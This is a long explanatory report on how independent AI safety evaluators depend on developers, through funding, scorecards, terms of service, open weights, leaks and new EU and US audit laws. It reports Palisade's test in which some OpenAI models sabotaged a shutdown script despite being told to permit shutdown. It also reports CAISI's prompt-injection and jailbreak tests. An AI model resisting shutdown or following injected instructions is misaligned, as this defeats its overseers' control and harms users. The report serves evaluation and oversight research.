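Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a record $81.3 billion offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The listing made existing pledges far more valuable. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated at the time that each had about $3.7 billion, which put their pledges at about $21 billion in total.

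The November figure is easy to check from the founders' shareholdings. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder holds about 240 million shares, and Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* gives similar numbers. Together, the seven founders hold about 1.68 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, 80% of those shares are worth about $112 billion.

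The founders don't have to give any of it. Anthropic's listing documents state that the pledges are not legally binding, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). The founders can also choose other causes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one of them will give to a savings program for children.

At least 50 current and former Anthropic staff have promised a tenth of their income to charity through the group Giving What We Can. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats the non-cash expense of this matching as a cost to the company's other shareholders.

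Most of this money is not available yet. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day.

The prospect of gifts could influence outside groups before any money arrives. Takvim reports that some employees have hosted charity representatives at Anthropic's San Francisco offices to work out how to give. A safety group that hopes for such a gift has a reason to be polite about Anthropic. If it criticizes the company harshly and the donor then chooses a different group, the donor needn't explain the choice, which may have had nothing to do with the criticism. Influence through private gifts would therefore be harder to detect than a canceled contract.

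Charities that receive Anthropic shares will also have little say in how the company behaves. The co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, so they can give away most of their wealth without losing control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects them to largely run the company indefinitely.

### What a fall in the share price would do

Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder has $10 billion, of which 40% is shares in one developer. If those shares lose half their value, the funder loses $2 billion, or a fifth of its assets:

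0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20.

If a funder gives away 5% of its assets each year and those assets fall from $10 billion to $8 billion, its annual grants fall from $500 million to $400 million. If it cut every grant equally, an evaluator that gets 30% of its $20 million budget from this funder would lose $1.2 million.

Both the funder and the evaluator therefore have an interest in the developer's success. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, groups that its charitable arm supported lost money they had expected. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

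But this interest is a weak reason to soften a report. If a report cut the developer's share price by 5%, the funder would lose 2% of its assets, and the evaluator would lose about $120,000. If the report annoyed the funder into withdrawing its support, the evaluator would lose $6 million. The funder's reaction to criticism therefore matters far more than its share price losses, and the size of its shareholding doesn't show how it would react.

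To show that a shareholding influenced a grant, a critic would need evidence such as a message asking for changes or a refusal of funding after a harsh report. A pattern of grants to lenient evaluators would suggest influence, but the funder might have chosen groups it already agreed with. That would still tilt the field toward the funder's views, even if no evaluator changed its findings to get money.

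### Whether donors have protected their companies

On balance, the public evidence points against such pressure. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's automated research argument on May 8, in the middle of the six months in which METR raised about $71 million. Donors may have committed some of that money earlier, but the criticism plainly did not ruin METR's fundraising.

Moskovitz has himself criticized Anthropic, telling *The New York Times* on the eve of the company's listing that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had earlier donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more commercial. A funder who says this in public is unlikely to punish a grantee for agreeing with him. But he called on all developers to slow down, which would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

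Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, is an even clearer case because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. The pause would have applied to Anthropic too, although it would arguably have hurt OpenAI most, since OpenAI was ahead at the time. An investor who only wanted AI shares to rise would be unlikely to help build a group that campaigned to stop the training of more powerful models.

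The Hugging Face investigation also fits badly with the idea that money from Anthropic's shares steers evaluators. If Redwood had wanted to protect Coefficient's wealth, it would have had a reason to be hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But METR and Redwood said they worried about deterring future invitations, and that pressure seems to have mattered more in this case than the funder's investments.

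Bass could explain some of this away. He argues that groups funded by Anthropic's wealth also spread alarm about AI, which makes Anthropic's models seem more powerful and helps the company win favorable regulation. On this view, reassuring and frightening reports both serve Anthropic, so no report could count against his theory. His post gives no evidence about how funders chose their grantees, which he would need to support the theory.

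The record may be a poor guide to the future because it mostly concerns donors who had other sources of wealth and were willing to criticize Anthropic. New donors who still work there may be more protective. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Smith describes it as a favorite of Anthropic executives, and its co-founder Karnofsky now works at the company. If Anthropic staff become a large share of its donors, Coefficient will have more to lose by supporting groups they dislike. Critics who were turned down for a grant, or never applied, would also be hard to find.

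### Where evaluators draw the line

METR has tightened its rules on donations. It was once open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding. Now it cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. The change is expensive because it rules out gifts from Anthropic's 5,300 employees just as many of them are becoming rich.

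The rule covers a developer's employees but not its outside investors. A junior Anthropic engineer can't give METR $100, while an outside investor with a large stake can support it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This makes some sense because an employee might help decide what METR sees or how the company responds to its findings, and an outside investor usually would not. But an investor with a billion dollars in shares has far more to lose from an unfavorable report than the engineer.

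Pooled funds, which combine many people's donations, complicate the rule further. METR accepts money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and its managers chose METR, the grant would not obviously count as a gift the employee directed. The managers' independence would protect METR, because the employee could not withdraw that grant after a critical report, though the employee could still stop giving to the fund.

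Epoch is less strict than METR about whose money it takes but more open about the amounts. It discloses that Coefficient supplies nearly all of its listed donations, while METR gives only donors' names. Ideally an evaluator would restrict its funding sources as METR does and publish the amounts as Epoch does. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It explains that any gains would give it more money in a world where its work matters most. This argument is reasonable for a research group that tracks the whole industry, but it would be hard to defend for an evaluator whose report could delay a particular company's product.

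Funders could remove most of the conflict by selling their shares in developers and investing the money broadly. The nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake may have to wait to sell. If Bass's figure is right, the stake was about 0.8% of Anthropic at the May valuation, and The Tech Portal reports that holders of more than 0.5% may be unable to sell for up to a year after the listing.

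## Assessments made without a developer's cooperation

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Some assessors ask developers for nothing and work from companies' published documents, products anyone can buy, models anyone can download, or what insiders disclose. Others would welcome help, but the company ignores their questions. A developer can't stop either kind of assessment by withdrawing access, but it still has a lot of influence over what the assessor can find out.

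### Public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, mostly from public sources. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best. The experts included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

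The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April, but it graded even those that did not respond. The table compares the July scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Yes |
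| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | — | 0.33 | — | No |

Small changes in these scores mean little. The July edition had one new grader and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C on the scorecard, but the report's text still lists it as a C+.

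Companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey questions lost points most clearly in the analysis of whistleblowing policies. The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gave 0 wherever it had no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its rules in the survey and averaged 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI, which publishes its policy. Z.ai returned the survey without answering the whistleblowing questions and got 0. xAI sent nothing in 2026 but got 1.0 because the institute used its answers from the December edition.

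Giving 0 for missing information encourages companies to disclose more, but it treats an unpublished policy like a nonexistent one. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy, but it averaged only 0.5 because outsiders can't read it. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

The rest of the index had no such rule, so the graders decided for themselves how to interpret a lack of public information. For example, nobody had publicly reported retaliation against a whistleblower at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some graders thought this left them little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported incidents.

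xAI had the second-largest fall, in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Its silence counted against it directly, since answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. But the graders also criticized xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale, and over gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai answered the survey and lost more than Alibaba, which didn't, so silence alone is a poor explanation of the scores.

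Public documents are good evidence of broken or weakened promises because an outsider can compare what a company wrote at different times. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Z.ai and Mistral promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so by June 2026.

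Some useful documents are in government files, where a company has less control over them. Outsiders could check xAI's corporate filings, for example, without its cooperation. xAI became a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good, in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. According to the index, it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation as late as May 2025, before the change became widely known.

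Documents contain much less information about what happens inside a company. Developers rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights from theft, so the institute could not assess this. It also had to assume that official reports were true. Some of its more useful facts came from the companies' answers to its survey. OpenAI, for instance, said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

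The Future of Life Institute can also be biased without depending on developers. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader who had signed it. A developer could have excellent safety practices and still oppose a ban. Critics could also point out that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, has invested in Anthropic, which ranked first. The outside panel set the grades, which makes favoritism less likely, but readers can't check for it because individual experts' grades are confidential.

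### Other scorecards and who maintains them

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' risk management. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and called even the best of them "weak". Google DeepMind scored low despite good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. The ratings therefore measure what a company has committed to do, so a company that does more than it promises will get too low a score.

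*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a similar approach and explains each score in more detail. It uses 65 weighted criteria to compare the policies of 12 companies with practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each score comes with supporting quotations and reasoning, so a company that objects can point to the quotation or reasoning it disputes.

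The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks, and AI Safety Claims, which examined companies' arguments that their models were safe. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, has tracked whether companies kept their Seoul promises. It has also logged changes to their published policies, which is useful because companies may not announce them.

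According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI's ratings were up to date in July 2026, but Stein-Perlman had last updated both of his sites in September 2025. His sites relied on public information, so developers hadn't shut them out. But a tracker that one person runs can lapse when that person moves on, and its grades soon become misleading. A scorecard doesn't need developers to grant access, but someone still has to fund the work or do it unpaid.

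These scorecards are also less independent of each other than they look. The Future of Life Institute's panel did its own grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research for another section. If the scorecards agree that Anthropic's framework is better than xAI's, that is partly because they relied on the same evidence.

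### Paid public interfaces

After a company releases a model, outsiders can pay to test it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other groups run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that measure, for example, how often a model complies with harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute used several of these in its grades for current harms. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, and Mistral and DeepSeek did poorly. But the graders warned that a good score showed little more than "basic functionality", because models with good scores had also featured in lawsuits over users' suicides.

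Outsiders can also design their own experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, tested whether models would let someone turn them off. It gave each model a series of simple math problems and warned partway through that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next one. It also told the model to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 of 100 and o4-mini in 1 of 100. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models that Palisade tested under the same instructions all complied.

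Palisade did only 100 runs, so o3's true sabotage rate in this setup could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. Palisade also couldn't see o3's full reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't show it to ordinary customers, so it had little direct evidence of why the model behaved this way. Researchers at Google DeepMind later repeated the experiment and found the sabotage stopped when the instructions clearly gave the shutdown priority over the math problems. This suggests at least some of the behavior came from ambiguous instructions.

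Google DeepMind's researchers could check Palisade's result because the same models were publicly available. If Palisade had worked under a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, a rival company could not have repeated its tests so easily.

Outsiders can even use an interface to extract documents that a company hasn't published. In 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, extracted a text of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5, describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic and that the company had used it in training. Without that confirmation, outsiders could not have been sure that Claude hadn't made the text up.

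Outside assessors can also compare companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, under identical conditions, the safeguards of two leading models held, while those of two others failed at a cost of under $300 each.

### Terms of service and the safe harbor proposal

A company's power over its customers comes mainly from its terms of service. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wrote in a blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' flaws. A company could suspend a researcher's account or sue, and researchers often had no formal way to appeal a suspension. A suspension alone can be serious, because the researcher may need the same account for other projects.

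The threat of a lawsuit was also plausible. Security researchers had faced claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking. That was a commercial dispute over copyright, but a safety researcher might reasonably worry that a company would use the same argument again.

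Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises:

- **A legal safe harbor**: the company would not sue people for good-faith research in the public interest.
- **A technical safe harbor**: the company would not suspend their accounts or otherwise block the research.

Researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Both promises would cover any flaw in a system, whereas existing protections mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts.

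The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher who asks a model for dangerous instructions looks like a criminal doing the same. A company could approve researchers in advance, but it could then reject its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent third parties help with these decisions, or at least review suspensions that seem unfair. They also argued that strict enforcement mostly deters honest researchers, since malicious users do not care about the terms.

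Companies adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed researchers to test its models by attacking them if they reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a security researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises give little protection to someone whose findings embarrass them.

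Companies have also made research cheaper. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 2026 Anthropic usually gave approved safety researchers $1,000 in credits for using its models, and OpenAI gave up to $1,000. Credits help a student who can't afford to run an experiment, but the company chooses who receives them, and they don't protect researchers from suspension. Adan and colleagues cite the 2024 proposal for their warning about lost access and legal threats, so the warning isn't new evidence of how companies treat researchers now.

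Evaluators who test models as ordinary customers depend less on developers' cooperation than invited evaluators do. If OpenAI closed Palisade's account, another group could repeat the shutdown experiment, and the suspension would draw more attention to it. A lone researcher with no institution or lawyer would have a weaker fallback. Customers also can't test a model before its release or see how a company uses it internally. Even invited evaluators can be too late to assess a model before the company uses it internally. OpenAI has disclosed that its external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

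### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over who tests the model. The Future of Life Institute counts the open-weight releases of Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral as deep access in practice. DeepSeek goes further by also publishing intermediate checkpoints, which let researchers study how a model changes during training. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all ignored the institute's survey, yet outsiders can inspect their models far more thoroughly than Claude or ChatGPT. xAI did not answer the survey either, and the institute found no evidence that it gave outside researchers deep access.

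In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation center, downloaded the public weights of three DeepSeek models, ran them on its own servers and compared them with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 19 benchmarks. In one set of tests, it hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read while doing a task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

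DeepSeek could neither prevent these tests nor edit the report, whereas CAISI needs developers' agreement to work on unreleased American models. But although CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, it still had a reason to want the company to do badly. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates.

The results also apply to the downloaded models rather than to DeepSeek's own app, where the company could add filters. Testing the downloaded models is the right way to assess what someone could do with the weights, because a user who runs the model privately can leave such filters out. It is less informative about the risk to ordinary app users.

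Evaluators can also test open models as substitutes for closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, an evaluator who wants to know whether today's closed models can do something dangerous could wait four months and test an open model of similar ability with full white-box access. Thorough testing might take another month, so the results would arrive about five months after the closed model's release, which is too late to affect the release but soon enough to inform a law or a safety standard.

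Open models are better substitutes for closed ones in studies of ability than in studies of behavior. Two models with the same score on a programming test may have had very different training, and one might deceive its users while the other doesn't. Finding a hidden behavior in a DeepSeek model is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude has it. The four-month gap is also measured against released models. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, so open models are more than four months behind the leading companies' internal systems.

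Published weights don't show how a company is run either. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment because they had disclosed almost nothing about how they look for dangers before a release. An outsider with the weights can test a model for some of those dangers but can't learn whether managers ignored a warning.

Researchers who rely on open weights can keep studying older models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But the developer can choose not to release the weights of its next model.

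### Leaks and whistleblowers

Insiders can disclose things that outsiders cannot learn from published documents or from the models themselves. In July 2025 leaked documents and messages showed that xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces to help train Grok to recognize emotions. Employees were uneasy about consent forms that gave xAI permanent rights to the recordings. By late 2025 xAI had not publicly responded, so outsiders did not know what it had done about the complaints.

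Assessors who rely on leaks can't choose what they receive. An employee may pass on the worst messages and leave out the reply in which a manager fixed the problem. An evaluator working inside the company could ask for the rest of the conversation, but an outsider usually has to decide whether to publish based on the leaked messages alone.

A company can also discourage insiders from speaking. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), wrote a critical memoir after signing a non-disparagement agreement with the company. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case is not about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta who signed a similar agreement would have reason to fear similar penalties.

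The whistleblowing scores are also relevant to invited evaluators. The Future of Life Institute checked whether company policies protect staff who report, among other things, that the company deceived an outside evaluator or suppressed a safety result. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10 out of 10 on this item, and OpenAI scored 2. Anthropic and Google also scored 10 for protecting employees who take concerns about AI risk to outside safety bodies and regulators, while OpenAI and Meta scored 0.

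These scores predate OpenAI's dismissal of employees who believed it had fired them for communicating with outside evaluators. They show that OpenAI's written policy gave staff little assurance against being fired for such communication, though not who was right in the dispute.

Graders thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their whistleblowing policies. No company got any points for monitoring whether a whistleblower suffered retaliation after an investigation ended. Some states now protect AI whistleblowers by law, which gives employees firmer protection than a company's promise.

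### Whether companies changed their conduct

Leaks produced the clearest case of an uninvited disclosure changing a developer's conduct. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox published company documents about the practice, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these agreements. In July, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the scandal at OpenAI influenced Anthropic.

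OpenAI's change to its safe harbor is another good example, because Longpre and colleagues say the company made it in response to their draft. They have an interest in claiming credit, but the new wording matched what they were asking for. It was also an easy concession, since OpenAI kept control of its accounts and did not have to show anyone an unreleased model.

The *AI Safety Index* has persuaded some companies to disclose more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. Five answered again in 2026, and Google's answers included details of a whistleblowing policy that it doesn't publish. A company that wants a better grade has a reason to volunteer information, which gives the institute some bargaining power even though it has no access to offer or withdraw.

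It is much harder to show that a grade made any company safer. Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in July than in December. Meta was the exception, and the graders noted that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. Five companies had published or updated safety frameworks, but they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute had urged some of these improvements, but so had many other people.

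Press attention is easier to document. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature* among the outlets that featured its December edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July edition and named the four companies that hadn't answered the survey. Such coverage makes not answering more embarrassing, which may help explain why companies fill it in. It did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their commitments to pause.

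## Access required by law

When four companies ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, the institute could only mark them down. A regulator with the power to demand answers can fine a company for not answering. The European Union and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to give outsiders access, California has begun to regulate evaluators, and members of Congress have proposed going further. The table shows the status of the main laws in October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the American ones. A dash means no information.

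| Law | Status | What it requires | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | In force | Providers of general-purpose AI models must give the European Commission information and model access on request, and correct problems it finds | August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year | January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
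| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | The state must set up a system for designating qualified evaluators | January 1, 2028, at the latest | None for developers, who need not hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state | 2029 | — |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would undergo an assessment every six months | — | — |

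### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has the strongest powers, which cover general-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). If that information is not enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

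*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission can ask for in an evaluation, including the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also demand every level of access that the provider's employees have, which is roughly what Altman promised outside evaluators in September.

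The Commission can also order a provider to switch off logging while the Commission tests its model. Otherwise, the provider could see what the evaluators had asked and prepare its next model for the same questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has initial evidence that the provider broke the Act.

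A developer that sells in Europe therefore risks a large fine if it refuses the Commission. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. The developer could keep a model out of the EU, but it would lose a lot of customers.

Outside evaluators don't have these rights themselves. METR, for example, could evaluate a model under Article 92 only if the Commission appointed it as an independent expert. Appointed experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings. They might see more of a model than METR sees at Anthropic but be able to tell the public less. They would also depend on the Commission instead of the developer. The Commission has less reason to hide a model's faults, but it might have political reasons to treat an American company gently or harshly.

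Evaluators will still need a developer's permission to test most new models before launch, because the Commission's power is not a routine check before every release. The regulation does not require the Commission to announce a request for access or publish an evaluation, so outsiders may not find out when it first uses the power.

### Older powers of regulators and courts

American regulators can also use laws that predate modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to ask how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. But the FTC chooses the questions, and the law generally bars it from publishing trade secrets it obtains this way. Outside evaluators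 benefit only if the FTC publishes a report or brings a case.

Lawsuits can force disclosure too. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff can obtain internal records that developers would not disclose in a survey. In November 2025, the judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. But plaintiffs can ask only for evidence relevant to their claims, and courts often keep it confidential. A copyright case, for example, could reveal a lot about a model's training data without showing whether the model tries to evade its developer's monitoring.

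### One Illinois audit from hiring to publication

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws on frontier AI, but that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

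Suppose such a company faces its first audit in 2028. It influences the audit before it hires an auditor, because it writes the safety framework that the auditor will check. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but leaves the content to the company. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any major change with a justification within 30 days.

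The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits of catastrophic risk assessments, but the auditor's job is not to test models for danger. A company could pass by promising little in its framework and then following it. It has a reason to promise little, since the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

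The company then chooses an auditor and agrees on a fee. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers clarified who could do the audits after John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that the bill didn't rule out his next-door neighbor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't tie the fee to the results. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. No official has to approve the company's choice, and the company can hire a different auditor the following year.

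That freedom can influence an auditor even though the fee is fixed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit pays $2 million, and that the company is 90% likely to rehire an auditor who writes a favorable report but 50% likely to rehire one who writes a critical report. The critical report then reduces the auditor's expected income from the next audit by

(0.90 − 0.50) × $2 million = $800,000.

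Once hired, the auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers added protocols for protecting proprietary information in amendments responding to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others.

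The Act doesn't mention running tests on a model or interviewing staff, so an auditor who wants to do either may have to ask the company's permission. It also doesn't designate anyone to settle disputes over which materials are necessary. The attorney general could sue the company for failing to have a proper audit, but a lawsuit would probably come too late to help the auditor.

Employees may also be reluctant to volunteer information. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company, but it does not list the auditor. An employee who knew that a safety test was never run would have clearer protection for telling the attorney general than for telling the auditor.

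The company has the least control over the report itself. The auditor must state whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls and sign the report. The Act gives the company no right to approve or edit the text, unlike the agreement under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company regains some control at publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must post a redacted copy and a summary, which it can write itself. It can redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general also receives the redacted copy and has no automatic right to the full one. However, the Act exempts full copies held by the state from public records requests,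 which implies that the state may sometimes obtain one.

The company can also impose confidentiality requirements that might prevent the auditor from publicly disputing a redaction. METR has the right to publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic, so the public could learn less from a compulsory audit than from a voluntary arrangement with good terms.

A bad report doesn't stop the company from selling its model. The attorney general decides whether to sue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

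SB 315 removes the most important power developers have under voluntary arrangements, which is to go without any outside check. But a developer can still replace any particular auditor. Auditors as a group will therefore depend less on developers' goodwill than evaluators do now, though each firm competing for the work may depend on it just as much.

### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to select and regulate independent verification organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but it doesn't require developers to use them. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers once planned to reward developers for using these organizations. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff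 proved otherwise. The final law omits this presumption, so demand for the organizations depends on developers' goodwill or on other laws.

Connecticut kept a similar incentive in a pilot program created in May 2026 for up to five verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies verified by these organizations can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This should bring the organizations more customers, but it also makes a favorable verdict more valuable, which gives developers more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

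California's designations could still be useful in Illinois. Illinois does not require developers to hire a designated organization, but a developer could do so to show that its auditor is competent.

The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments of whether very large frontier developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce would conduct them, and CAISI would develop standards for the work. If the bill passed, these assessments might replace the Illinois audits, because SB 315 lets developers comply through a federal rule that Illinois recognizes as equivalent. A separate discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the assessors and would override some state laws.

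Licensing would stop a developer from hiring an unqualified evaluator, but the developer could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. Evaluators would also depend on the Commerce Department, so they could worry about displeasing the government as well as the developer.

### Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers

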